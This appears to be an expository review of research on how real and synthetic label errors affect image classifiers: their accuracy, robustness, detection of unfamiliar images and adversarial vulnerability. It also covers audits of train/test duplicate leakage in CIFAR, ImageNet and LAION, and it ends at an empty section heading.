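Random labels are easy to plant but unlike most real errors. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) collected real errors by searching Google for the classes in Mini-ImageNet (100 ImageNet classes) and Stanford Cars (196 car models). Annotators checked whether each of 212,588 images matched its label. Jiang and colleagues then replaced between 0% and 80% of the original training images with wrongly labelled ones from the web. For comparison, they made versions with the same rates of uniformly random labels.

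The web errors did much less damage than the uniform ones. For example, Jiang and Yang (2020) report in *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels* that a network trained on Stanford Cars with 60% wrong labels scored 66% with web noise and 9% with uniform noise.

One likely reason is that images found by a search tend to resemble the class on their label. Another is that many show something outside the class list, such as a fly labelled "ladybug" in a dataset with no class for flies. These images do not teach the network to misname any class in the test. Rolnick and colleagues found a similar effect when they added randomly labelled images to CIFAR-10. Images from CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy only about half as much as images from CIFAR-10 itself.

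Early stopping also helped less with web noise. On Mini-ImageNet with 60% uniform noise, a network pretrained on ImageNet fell from a peak of 80.5% accuracy to 40.9% by the end of training. With web noise, it fell from 78.6% to 70.3%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that networks may not learn general patterns first when the errors come from the web. But the smaller drop could also mean that memorising these errors does little harm, so it is weak evidence against Arpit and colleagues' account.

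The type of label noise changed which training method scored higher. MentorNet gives less weight to images whose labels the network finds hard to fit, while Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. On Stanford Cars, with 40% wrong labels and a pretrained network, MentorNet was more accurate with uniform noise (80.9% to 73.6%), but Mixup was more accurate with web noise (84.8% to 81.9%). The ranking also reversed between the two noise types when accuracy was averaged over all ten noise levels. Web errors look more like correct examples, which probably makes them harder for MentorNet to identify.

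These are each method's best scores at any point in training, so a developer would need clean labels to decide when to stop. The scores at the end of training show the same reversal, with MentorNet ahead by 11.2 points under uniform noise and behind by 3.3 under web noise.

Jiang and colleagues' method, MentorMix, combines MentorNet and Mixup and did best in most of their tests. But when they trained networks from scratch on Stanford Cars with 40% noise, MentorMix was 7.2 points more accurate than dropout with uniform noise and 3 points less accurate with web noise.

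### Human errors on CIFAR images

Human labelling errors can reduce accuracy more than synthetic ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* trained networks on the human labels in CIFAR-N and on synthetic labels with the same class confusions. With the majority-vote labels, about 9% of which were wrong, ordinary training reached 87.8% accuracy on the human labels and 92.1% on the synthetic ones. The table shows the results with the "worst" labels, about 40% of which were wrong.

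| Training method | Synthetic errors | Human errors |
|---|---|---|
| Divide-Mix | 92.9% | 92.6% |
| Negative-LS | 87.0% | 83.0% |
| Forward T | 86.9% | 79.8% |
| Ordinary training | 86.7% | 77.7% |
| Peer Loss | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| F-Div | 86.7% | 82.5% |
| Co-teaching+ | 85.9% | 83.3% |
| CAL | 85.8% | 85.4% |

Divide-Mix, which sets aside suspect labels but still uses the images, ranked first on both synthetic and human errors. The other seven methods were within 1.2 points of each other on synthetic errors but spread over 7.7 points on human errors. CAL, which was designed for image-dependent noise, rose from last place on synthetic errors to second on human errors. Forward T, which corrects only for class-dependent noise, fell from third to seventh.

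Small differences in the synthetic column may be due to chance, but one reversal appeared in all five CIFAR-10 label sets. Ordinary training beat Co-teaching+, a variant of co-teaching, by 0.4 to 0.8 points on the synthetic versions but lost to it by 2.8 to 5.6 points on the human versions. The five sets share the same images and annotators, so they are not independent tests.

On CIFAR-100, the type of label noise mattered less, but adding noise still changed how the methods ranked. Ordinary training was more accurate than Co-teaching+ with clean labels (76.7% to 71.0%) but less accurate with noisy human labels (55.5% to 57.9%).

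Networks can still become more accurate than the people who labelled their training data. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) used thirteen methods to train classifiers on CIFAR-N labels. The classifiers scored 84.5% to 90.0% on held-out images, compared with about 82% for the annotators. The classifiers tended to make the same mistakes as each other, even when trained on different annotators' labels.

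The web and CIFAR-N results are compatible because they compare real errors with different kinds of synthetic noise. Jiang and colleagues' baseline was uniform noise, and many of their mislabelled web images showed objects outside the class list. In CIFAR-N, every image belongs to one of the classes, and the synthetic baseline already reproduces which classes people confuse. The remaining difference is that people tend to mislabel ambiguous images. A network can learn such errors as a pattern, for example that a certain kind of truck is an "automobile". *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* found that networks memorised human errors more readily than synthetic ones.

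### Pretrained networks

Pretraining greatly reduces the damage from label noise in later training. On Stanford Cars with 60% uniform noise, Jiang and colleagues' network reached a peak accuracy of 47.5% when pretrained on ImageNet and 9.1% when trained from scratch. With web noise, the figures were 73.2% and 66.2%. The benefit looks even larger on Mini-ImageNet, but that comparison is less fair because Mini-ImageNet's images come from ImageNet, so the pretrained network had already learned those classes.

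Pretraining also helped preserve the architectures' ImageNet ranking. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned seven networks whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 72% to 83%. Networks that did better on ImageNet also tended to do better after training on web noise, with correlations of 0.91 on Mini-ImageNet and 0.88 on Stanford Cars. The researchers found no such correlation when they trained the same architectures from scratch.

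ImageNet's training set probably has many wrong labels, as its validation set does, although Jiang and colleagues describe ImageNet as clean. Pretraining can therefore be very useful even when the labels are imperfect. But all seven networks learned from the same ImageNet labels, so the experiment does not show how much correcting those labels would have helped, or whether errors in pretraining favour some architectures over others. The networks were also all convolutional, so the results are only indirect evidence about newer designs such as vision transformers.

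### Limits of planted noise

Planted noise adds to any errors a dataset already has. Jiang and colleagues' "0%" version of Mini-ImageNet uses ImageNet's original labels, and its 5,000 test images come from ImageNet's validation set. The experiments therefore measure the effect of additional errors, not the full difference between faulty and correct labels.

Many of the largest effects also occur at noise rates much higher than those in widely used benchmarks. With 10% noise on Stanford Cars, MentorNet beat Mixup by only 0.4 points under uniform noise and trailed it by 1.6 points under web noise.

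Because the planted errors are only in the training set, learning them can only lower a classifier's test accuracy. A method that resists wrong labels will therefore look better on such a benchmark than on one whose test labels share the training set's mistakes.

Finally, some of the "errors" in CIFAR-100N correctly describe another object in the picture, which planted noise cannot reproduce. For example, annotators often chose "man" for a photograph of a man holding a flatfish that was originally labelled "flatfish". The reported error rate of 40% includes such answers, and the test also marks a model wrong for giving them.

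## Planted wrong labels and robustness

Wrong training labels can change how a classifier behaves on images unlike its training images, even when an ordinary test shows little damage. In some experiments with planted wrong labels, the models that scored higher on familiar images scored lower on new kinds of images. Wrong labels also make it harder to detect when an image is unfamiliar, and they make classifiers easier to fool with tiny changes to an image.

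### Predicting accuracy under new conditions

*In-distribution accuracy* is a model's accuracy on new images of the same kind as its training images. *Out-of-distribution accuracy* is its accuracy on images that differ systematically from the training images, such as satellite photographs from later years. Developers can't test every condition in which a model might be used, so they often choose the model with the highest in-distribution accuracy and expect it to do best in other conditions too.

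*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) strongly supports this habit. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's in-distribution accuracy against its out-of-distribution accuracy, on axes that spread out scores near 0% and 100%. The points usually fell close to a straight line. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, the line explained 99.6% of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy. For 162 models of satellite images, it explained 98.4%. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line. Researchers therefore measure a model's *effective robustness* by how far it lies above or below the line.

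The linear trend did not hold on every dataset. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from a new hospital.

### Coloured digits and satellite images

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that label noise can reverse the relation. In their first experiment, the task was to tell whether an MNIST digit was below five. They corrupted the labels at a set rate and coloured the digits so that colour gave a clue to the label. Colour matched the label on 35% of the images in one half of the training data and 70% in the other, but on only 10% in the out-of-distribution test. A network that relied on colour would therefore do badly on that test.

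Sanyal and colleagues trained three-layer networks of many widths until they fitted every training label. Networks with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher out-of-distribution accuracy at the two lower noise rates, but lower out-of-distribution accuracy at the two higher rates.

The second experiment used satellite images of five kinds of site in five regions of the world. Sanyal and colleagues selected the training images so that 90% followed a fixed pairing of region and class (military facilities, for example, came mostly from Asia). They then applied noise to each training label with a probability of 0.5 and fine-tuned about 400 networks that had been pretrained on ImageNet. The out-of-distribution test used later photographs without this pairing.

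| Training data and models | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|
| Clean labels, planted pairing, every label fitted | positive |
| Noisy labels, planted pairing, every label fitted | negative |
| Noisy labels, planted pairing, not every label fitted | positive but weaker |
| Noisy labels, no planted pairing | almost none |

The reversal needed both the noise and the planted link between region and class. Without the link, in-distribution accuracy no longer predicted robustness, which is already a problem for a developer who relies on it. The role of memorisation is less certain because the models that did not fit every label had stopped training early, were narrower or had stronger penalties on large weights. Any of these differences might itself affect robustness.

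### How memorised labels can cause the reversal

Sanyal and colleagues explain the result with a linear classifier for two classes. It multiplies each feature of an image by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses the class by the sign of the total. A few *signal* features determine the true class, and the rest are *nuisance* features unrelated to it. New conditions change only the nuisance features, so a model that used only the signal features would be unaffected.

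However, the signal cannot explain a wrong label. To fit one, the model must put weight on nuisance features, such as chance details of that image. On familiar images, these details vary at random and their contributions largely cancel out. Under new conditions, many of them may shift in the same harmful direction.

The theorem gives three conditions under which this causes errors. Let n be the number of nuisance features that the model uses.

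1. The weight on each of these features has a size of at least τ and at most M.
2. The new conditions move the features against their weights, by an average of at least γ. (Features with larger weights count for more in this average.)
3. The model's totals are small enough to overturn. For images it places in the positive class, no total exceeds τγn.

If C is the largest of those totals and σ measures the random variation in the change, then the new conditions flip the model's answer on any image in the positive class with a probability of at least

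1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = n(τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²)

Many small nuisance weights can together cause many errors. Suppose each weight has a size of 0.1, the change averages 0.5 against each, σ is 1 and C is 0.5. With 10 nuisance features, the formula does not guarantee any errors. With 20, it guarantees that at least 46% of these answers flip, and with 40, at least 94%.

When some labels are wrong, adding training data can lower out-of-distribution accuracy. At a fixed noise rate, a training set ten times larger contains ten times as many wrong labels, and the model may need more nuisance features to fit them. The extra data also helps the model learn the signal, so its in-distribution accuracy rises. Sanyal and colleagues ran simulations with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% of labels flipped. As the training set grew, in-distribution accuracy rose and out-of-distribution accuracy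 fell. With clean labels, both rose.

The theorem concerns the errors of a single model. It does not prove that out-of-distribution accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises; the evidence for that comes from the experiments. Sanyal and colleagues also built their simulations to produce the effect. They computed a separate change for each trained model, moving nearly every nuisance feature by 0.25 in the direction opposite to its weight. A real change of camera or hospital does not depend on the model's weights. When they turned the change away from this worst direction, the relation between the two accuracies gradually became positive again. They argue that some misalignment is likely in practice, but the amount will vary.

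### Evidence from other settings

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, also found that label noise pushes models towards misleading clues, but reached a different conclusion about data. Suppose a background colour matches the true class in 90% of training images. With clean labels, a model that relies on colour must memorise the other 10%, while a model that relies on the object need not memorise any. If 25% of the labels are flipped, the colour model must memorise 30% of the images and the object model 25%. The noise cuts the object model's advantage from 10 percentage points to 5, so training is more likely to produce a model that relies on colour.

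That remaining 5% contains more images in a larger dataset, so more data favours the object model. In Qiao and Low's simulation, more data lowered every kind of test error despite the noise. Their result differs from that of Sanyal and colleagues because only the misleading clue changes in Qiao and Low's new conditions, while Sanyal and colleagues also disturb the features that the model used for memorising. When Qiao and Low added noise to real image datasets, training methods designed to resist misleading clues did not clearly beat ordinary training. They suspect that the problem is less pronounced in practice than in theory.

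Reversals can also occur without planted noise. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, found them on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) split existing out-of-distribution test sets into parts and found large, coherent groups of images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse, a pattern the overall average had hidden. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the usual positive relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy to benchmarks that leave out harmful changes in misleading clues.

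These papers make it more credible that the reversal is general, but they do not replicate the noise experiment. They suggest that misleading clues are the common ingredient, and that memorising wrong labels is one thing that can make models more sensitive to those clues. *ODP-Bench* (2025) is consistent with this. It tested methods that estimate a model's out-of-distribution accuracy without labels, and the methods failed on datasets where a misleading clue was strongly tied to the class. They worked again on groups of images without such a tie.

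### Detecting unfamiliar images

A classifier trained only on animals will still label a picture of a teapot as an animal. Developers can add a detector that flags unfamiliar images, usually by computing a score from the trained classifier's outputs or internal features. The standard measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that it rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses.

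Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested 20 detectors of unfamiliar images on 396 classifiers. They trained three network designs on 22 sets of labels, with three random starts each, and saved each network twice, at its best validation accuracy and at the end of training. The unfamiliar images came from seven other datasets, including house numbers, textures and food. When only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the median AUROC fell by more than five points.

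At the same noise rate, human, class-dependent and uniform errors led to similar accuracy, but uniform errors usually hurt detection most and human errors least. The best result on CIFAR-10 for the energy score, a detector that combines the network's raw scores for all classes, was 91.3% with clean labels. With 17% wrong labels, it was 89.9% for human errors, 81.9% for class-dependent errors and 77.9% for uniform ones. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that uniform errors make a network less confident about everything, whereas errors concentrated on certain images let it stay confident about the rest. There were exceptions. On clothing photographs with labels from shopping websites, the best result for a detector based on the network's confidence was 66.0% with the real errors and 73.9% with uniform ones.

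The similar accuracies are surprising because in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, ordinary training did clearly worse with human label errors than with class-dependent ones. The difference may arise because Humblot-Renaux and colleagues saved half of their networks at the point where the networks did best on clean validation labels, before they memorised more of the errors.

Many detectors also confuse unfamiliar images with familiar ones that the classifier gets wrong. A detector's overall AUROC is a weighted average:

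AUROC = accuracy × (AUROC on correctly classified images) + (1 − accuracy) × (AUROC on misclassified images)

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 90% on correctly classified images but only 50% on misclassified ones. Its overall AUROC is 88% for a classifier with 95% accuracy and 78% for one with 70%. The difference arises only because the more accurate classifier misclassifies fewer images. The confidence-based detector's median AUROC on misclassified images was about 50%, and more accurate classifiers did not fix this.

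Noise can also change which detector looks best. On CIFAR-100 with clean labels, ReAct reached 83.8%, slightly ahead of GRAM at 82.9%. With 40% uniform noise, ReAct fell to 67.6%, while GRAM slipped only to 82.6%. ReAct works from the network's final scores, while GRAM compares an image's internal features with those of familiar images. But these are each detector's best results, and GRAM did well with only one of the three network designs.

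Among training methods that resist label noise, a more accurate one can be worse at detecting images unlike its training data. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such methods, using the energy score for detection. On CIFAR-10 with 50% uniform noise, ProMix was more accurate than PSSCL (97.3% to 95.6%) but worse at detecting images from very different datasets (82.0% to 92.3%). On Animal-10N, a set of animal photographs with real label errors, ProMix was 12.4 points more accurate than UNICON but 4.2 points worse at detection. On Food-101N, which also has real label errors, the most accurate method was also the best at detection.

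Mao and colleagues ran each setting only once, and some of the differences may come from the training methods rather than the noise. Their comparison with clean training is more direct evidence. DivideMix made fewer mistakes when trained on noisy labels than on clean ones, but the AUROC on those mistakes fell from about 71% with clean labels to about 50% with noisy ones.

### Small changes that fool a classifier

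An *adversarial example* is an image with small, deliberately chosen changes that cause a classifier to mislabel it. Adversarial error is the share of test images that an attacker can cause to be misclassified with changes below a fixed limit. In *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?*, Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2021) argue that memorising wrong labels is one cause of adversarial error. A network that has memorised a frog labelled "truck" classifies that image, and often images very close to it, as a truck. An attacker can then slightly change a similar frog image so that the network classifies it as a truck too.

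The number of wrong labels needed can be small if the images form tight clusters. Suppose 100 equally common clusters cover all the data, each cluster contains one class, and 5% of labels are wrong. Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues' formula implies that about 15,000 training images are enough to be 95% sure that every cluster contains a wrong label. If a network fits all the labels, an attacker who can move an image across its cluster can then fool it on any image.

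The effect appears in a toy dataset built from one image of a 0 and one of a 1, with random variation added to each copy. At a moderate level of variation, test error stayed very low as the network began to memorise wrong labels, but adversarial error rose rapidly. Most successful attacks ended close to mislabelled training images. Far fewer attacks succeeded early in training, when the network had learned the digits but not yet the wrong labels.

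Adversarial error also rose much faster with label noise than ordinary test error did on MNIST and in three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022, *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*). Fooling one CIFAR-10 network on 80% of images took a change of about 0.004 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it was trained with 10% noise, but only about 0.001 with 70% noise.

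Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, makes it less vulnerable to attack partly by leaving wrong labels unlearned. Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues randomised 15% of the labels in MNIST. An ordinary network fitted all of them, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 training images, 994 of which had wrong labels. But randomising 15% of MNIST makes well over 6,000 labels wrong, so by these figures the adversarially trained network still fitted most of them. Adversarial training also tends to leave rare but correctly labelled images unlearned, which lowers accuracy on unattacked test images. Removing wrong labels did not by itself make networks robust, so memorising them can be only part of the cause of the vulnerability.

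The theory also does not fully explain the experimental results. Paleka and Sanyal doubt that real images form the tidy clusters that the earlier theorem requires. They proved a version without that assumption, but it would need more than 10^784 training images to explain an effect that appears on MNIST with 50,000. They also showed that no general theorem can do much better, because some classifiers can fit every wrong label and still resist attack. The way neural networks fit wrong labels must therefore add to the harm, but researchers cannot yet fully explain how.

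Human errors again did less damage than uniform ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit all of CIFAR-N's majority-vote labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On both datasets, uniform noise at the same rate made networks easier to fool than human errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on clean labels. Because people mostly mislabel unusual images, few test images lie close enough to a mislabelled training image for an attacker to exploit the error. Tests with uniform noise therefore probably overstate how much ordinary labelling mistakes weaken a classifier against attack.

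## Audits of images shared by training and test sets

Researchers can search public training sets for copies of test images, and have found them in many widely used image benchmarks, often affecting 1% to 10% of the test images. Without the leaked images, scores usually change by much less than that, and where researchers re-ranked trained models, only those that were nearly tied changed places. An audit alone cannot show exactly how much a leak adds to a score, because leaked images may be easier or more ambiguous than the rest.

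### Searching for near-duplicates

A search for near-duplicates typically has four steps:

1. A neural network turns each image into a *feature vector*, a list of several hundred numbers that describes its content. Similar pictures get similar vectors.
2. A search program finds each test image's nearest neighbours, the training images with the closest vectors.
3. The program flags the pairs whose similarity is above a threshold. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.
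4. A person looks at the flagged pairs and decides which ones really are duplicates.

The last step is slow, and audits of very large collections often skip it.

A *perceptual hash* can be used instead of a feature vector and takes less computation. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) describes a common version. A program converts the image to grayscale, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels and breaks it down into patterns of light and dark, from coarse to fine. For each of 64 coarse patterns, it records whether the pattern's strength is above or below the median. This gives a string of 64 ones and zeros, and two images count as duplicates if their strings differ in at most two places. Saving a picture again at lower quality barely changes the string, but cropping it or photographing the scene a second time can change many digits, so hashes miss many near-duplicates.

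With either method, a loose threshold flags pictures that merely look alike, and a strict one misses altered copies. Auditors describe this trade-off with *precision*, the share of flagged pairs that are real duplicates, and *recall*, the share of real duplicates that the search flags. *DataComp* (2023), a project that builds web-scale training sets, measured both on altered copies of benchmark images. A copy detector, a network trained to recognise altered copies, had 90% precision and 80% recall at a similarity threshold of 0.604. CLIP's features needed a threshold of 0.96 to reach the same precision, and recall was then only 2%.

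A threshold that works on one collection can fail on another. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) applied the same copy detector, at the same threshold, to the training data of an image-text model. The detector flagged 1,195 pairs, but a check by eye confirmed only 15 leaked images among 25,417. When real copies are this rare, even a low rate of false matches produces far more false pairs than real ones.

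The number of duplicates found also depends on how the auditor defines a duplicate. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 classes, such as letters and invoices. They counted two copies of the same form as near-duplicates even if people had filled them in differently, because the layout largely determines the class. They used CLIP features to find ten candidates for each test page, then compared visual details and text. On 1,472 hand-judged pairs, this method had 100% precision and 83% recall. It found a match in the training set for 35.2% of the test pages, from 2% of file folders to 82% of specifications. A perceptual hash would have missed many of these matches because it is sensitive to what people write on a form and to distortions between two scans of the same page.

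### Near-duplicates in CIFAR

In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) searched CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for test images with duplicates in the training set. They trained a small network on each training set and used its features to find the nearest training image for every test image. One annotator then reviewed the pairs, starting with the most similar, and stopped after 20 in a row that were clearly different. Duplicates included exact copies, edited versions of the same shot, and different pictures so alike that the difference shows only at second glance.

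Barz and Denzler report that 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images have duplicates. These figures include images whose duplicate is elsewhere in the test set. In CIFAR-10, 286 test images (2.9%) have duplicates in the training set, and in CIFAR-100, 891 (8.9%) do. Barz and Denzler suggest that CIFAR-100 has more duplicates because its classes are narrower, so it is harder to find 500 different pictures of maple trees than 5,000 of birds.

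Recht and colleagues counted about 800 duplicates in CIFAR-10, nearly three times as many as Barz and Denzler, who note the difference but do not explain it. The search methods probably account for much of it. Recht and colleagues checked ten neighbours of each test image instead of one, so they could find a duplicate that was not the closest match. They also had no stopping rule, and they defined duplicates differently, as images of the same object in the same pose.

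Barz and Denzler replaced all the duplicates with new images from 80 Million Tiny Images. They called the new test sets ciFAIR and tested six network designs on them.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | ciFAIR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ciFAIR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-11 | 94.09% | 93.57% | 72.18% | 68.66% |
| ResNet-110 | 94.74% | 94.23% | 73.95% | 70.76% |
| WRN-28-10 | 96.11% | 95.75% | 81.05% | 78.52% |
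| DenseNet-BC | 96.10% | 95.80% | 81.38% | 78.98% |
| ResNeXt-29 | 96.44% | 96.05% | 81.62% | 79.16% |
| PyramidNet | 96.42% | 96.00% | 82.95% | 80.62% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 points on CIFAR-100. The ranking of the networks stayed the same on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 only WRN and DenseNet swapped places. WRN had led by one image out of 10,000, and DenseNet then led by five, so the swap may be due to chance. The gap between the weakest and strongest networks on CIFAR-100 grew from 10.8 to 12.0 points, which fits the prediction that a leak shared by all models shrinks the differences between them.

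These drops overstate the effect of the duplicates. ResNet-110 classified 100% of the CIFAR-10 duplicates correctly and 97.1% of the CIFAR-100 ones. Removing the test images with duplicates in the training set would have lowered its accuracy by about 0.15 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on CIFAR-100, but its accuracy fell by 0.51 and 3.19 points on ciFAIR. The rest of the drop must come mainly from the replacement images, which were harder than the rest of the test set. The figures imply that ResNet-110 classified only about 84% of the new CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 95% of the remaining test images. Barz and Denzler checked each new image by hand to avoid such a difference, so matching the difficulty of an existing test set is evidently hard.

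### ImageNet and web-scale collections

Ramos and colleagues ran a much larger search, covering 20 splits (parts such as training or validation sets) of seven datasets. The largest collection was LAION-400M, about 400 million captioned web images used to train image-text models. They compared images by their CLIP feature vectors, counting a pair as identical at a similarity of 0.98 or more and as near-identical from 0.95 up to 0.98.

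They chose these thresholds by altering 5,000 photographs and searching for the originals in a set of 31,783. Both thresholds found every original when the photographs were unaltered. When the photographs were rotated, cropped, blurred or recoloured, the 0.98 threshold found 8% of the originals and the 0.95 threshold found 16%, so the audit probably misses many altered copies. False matches were extremely rare, but a low rate among 31,783 images does not guarantee a low number among 400 million.

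Every dataset with separate training and test images had some leakage between them. In ImageNet, 1.58% of validation images had an identical copy in the training set and another 1.78% had a near-identical one. Leakage into LAION was more common. LAION contained identical or near-identical copies of 4.64% of the test images in ImageNet, 4.59% of those in COCO (a set of everyday scenes) and 10.67% of those in OpenImages (a large collection of photographs from Flickr).

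To estimate the effect on scores, Ramos and colleagues tested an OpenCLIP model that had trained on LAION, using ImageNet's validation images.

| Validation images | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 54.18% |
| Identical copy in LAION | 271 | 60.15% |
| Identical or near-identical copy in LAION | 2,281 | 67.65% |
| Random sample of the same size | 2,281 | 54.84% |
| All except the 2,281 leaked images | 47,719 | 53.54% |

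Their table gives the size of the last group as 2,281, apparently a misprint for 47,719, the number left after removing 2,281 images from 50,000. With 47,719, the accuracies of the leaked and unleaked groups average to exactly 54.18%. A similar table for supervised classifiers gives 36,720 unleaked images where there should be 48,320.

The model scored 14 points higher on the leaked images than on the others. The leaked images make up only 4.6% of the validation set, so they raised the model's overall score by 0.64 points. That is enough to reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores if only one of them was trained on LAION.

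Identical copies had the opposite effect on supervised classifiers. ResNet-50 scored 80.37% on the whole validation set but only 30.16% on the 789 images with an identical copy in the training set. Of these images, 778 (98.61%) had a different label in each set, close to the 797 conflicting copies that Kisel and colleagues found. The network classified all 11 images with matching labels correctly. The dataset's makers may have removed duplicates within each class but not between classes, which would leave mostly conflicting pairs.

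Near-identical copies usually had the same label in both sets, and Ramos and colleagues' figures imply that ResNet-50 scored about 91% on them. But its losses on identical copies outweighed this gain, so removing both groups raised its score to 81.00%. Leakage within ImageNet therefore lowers the measured accuracy of this supervised classifier, while leakage into LAION raises that of an image-text model. Both effects favor the image-text model when the two are compared.

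### Overlap analyses by model developers

Developers of image-text models often run their own audits because their training data and the benchmarks both come from the web. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, examined 35 test datasets. CLIP's developers split each test set into images with and without a match in the training data, then compared CLIP's accuracy on the full set with its accuracy on the unmatched images. They did not remove test images before training, since that would have required knowing every future test set in advance.

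Nine datasets, including sets of synthetic images and sets made after CLIP's training data, had no detected overlap. The median overlap was 2.2%, and overlap changed the overall score by more than 0.1 points on only seven datasets. The largest estimated gain was 0.6 points on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs with 12.1% overlap.

CLIP's accuracy on Country211, the dataset with the most overlap, rose only 0.2 points, although 21.5% of the dataset's images had a match in the training data. Country211 tests whether a model can identify the country where a photograph was taken, and the captions in CLIP's training data often did not include the location. A leaked image may therefore do little to help an image-text model if its caption does not contain the answer.

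OpenCLIP's developers checked LAION-400M for copies of test images in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), counting only images with identical perceptual hashes. Ramos and colleagues summarise the rates as 1% to 5%. Their own search of the same collection found rates from 1.8% to 10.7% on five benchmarks. The two audits covered different selections of test sets, but requiring identical hashes would probably find fewer altered copies.

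Recent developers have used a wide range of thresholds:

- *ViCo* (2026), a model that writes code to reproduce charts, dropped training images if their hashes differed from a test image's in at most four places or if their CLIP features had a similarity of at least 0.88.
- *FineVision* (2025), a training set for multimodal language models, used a copy detector with a threshold of 0.95 to compare its images with 66 benchmarks. Its makers released it with the flagged images still included, because a high similarity does not prove that an image has leaked.
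- *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), a Vietnamese image-text model, used the same kind of copy detector with a threshold of 0.8. It flagged 401 of the 558 test images in one benchmark (71.9%), leaving only 157.

Some developers report very little overlap. *Bee* (2025) compared the 15 million training examples it released with 66,682 test samples and found two exact matches, or 29 under a looser rule. However, it matched images by perceptual hash, so it could easily have missed crops and second shots of the same scene.

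A low figure can also be a percentage of the training data instead of the test set. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) removed 0.19% of its training corpus for matching one of 62 benchmarks. In a corpus of ten million documents, that would be 19,000 documents, which is more than the number of images in the CIFAR-10 test set. A reader needs to know the share of test images with a match in the training data to judge how much leakage could change a score.

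### Leaked images may be unlike the rest

Most of these audits estimate the effect of leakage by comparing scores on the full test set and on the unleaked images. By the earlier formula, the difference equals the leaked share times the accuracy gap between leaked and unleaked images. For Birdsnap, the share is 12.1% and the difference is 0.6 points, so CLIP scored about 5 points higher on the leaked images than on the rest. This gap equals the benefit of leakage only if a model that had seen neither group would score equally well on both. Images that many websites copy may be unusually clear or typical examples of their class, which would make them easier for any model. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) criticises CLIP's analysis for assuming that the leaked images are like the rest of the test set.

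CLIP's developers pointed out that test images flagged as overlapping with the training data can differ from the rest in ways that hide a real benefit from leakage or create a false one. On Kinetics-700, a set of video clips, CLIP's accuracy was about 20% lower on the flagged examples. Many of these were black frames between scenes, which match each other but show nothing to classify. On CIFAR-100, many of the apparent duplicates were false matches between small, blurry objects such as birds and planes.

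Ramos and colleagues' results also suggest that the groups differ. Their OpenCLIP model scored 60.15% on images with an identical copy in LAION, but their figures imply about 69% on those with only a near-identical copy. If memorisation were the whole explanation, identical copies should have helped at least as much as near-identical ones. The group of identical copies is small, so chance may account for part of the gap. The random sample in their experiment shows how the model does on typical images, so it can't show how the model would have done on the leaked images without training on them.

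The same problem affects ResNet-50's score of 30.16% on identical copies. Ramos and colleagues attribute it to memorised training labels. But an image that annotators accepted under two different labels is likely to be ambiguous or to show two objects, so its label would be hard to predict even without memorisation. On Kisel and colleagues' 797 images, OpenCLIP matched only about 44% of the labels and EfficientNetV2 27%. OpenCLIP had not learned ImageNet's training labels, so conflicts among them cannot explain most of its low score. Memorisation may account for much of the 17-point difference between these two models, but probably not for the whole of ResNet-50's drop from 80% to 30%.

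A better control is a model that never trained on the leaked images. Larson and Leach tested several on their scanned pages. When they removed the test pages with a match in the training set, models trained on the benchmark lost 1.8 to 4.2 points. The scores of six models not trained on it, five that classify page images and one that reads the pages' text, changed by between −0.6 and +1.4 points. The remaining pages were therefore not much harder for these six models, and most of the trained models' drop probably came from no longer benefiting from duplicates.

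The control worked less well for models that read text. The scores of four language models that had not trained on the benchmark changed by between −2.6 and +0.3 points, so the remaining pages may be somewhat harder to classify from their words. Harder text, rather than leakage, may therefore explain part of one of the few rank changes in the audit. A classifier based on word counts scored 88.9% on all test pages, just ahead of SqueezeNet, a small image network, at 88.7%. Without the duplicates, the word-count classifier scored 84.7% and SqueezeNet 85.8%. Larson and Leach could have separated the two causes by retraining the models on a training set without the duplicates, but they did not retrain any.

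## Retraining experiments on leakage

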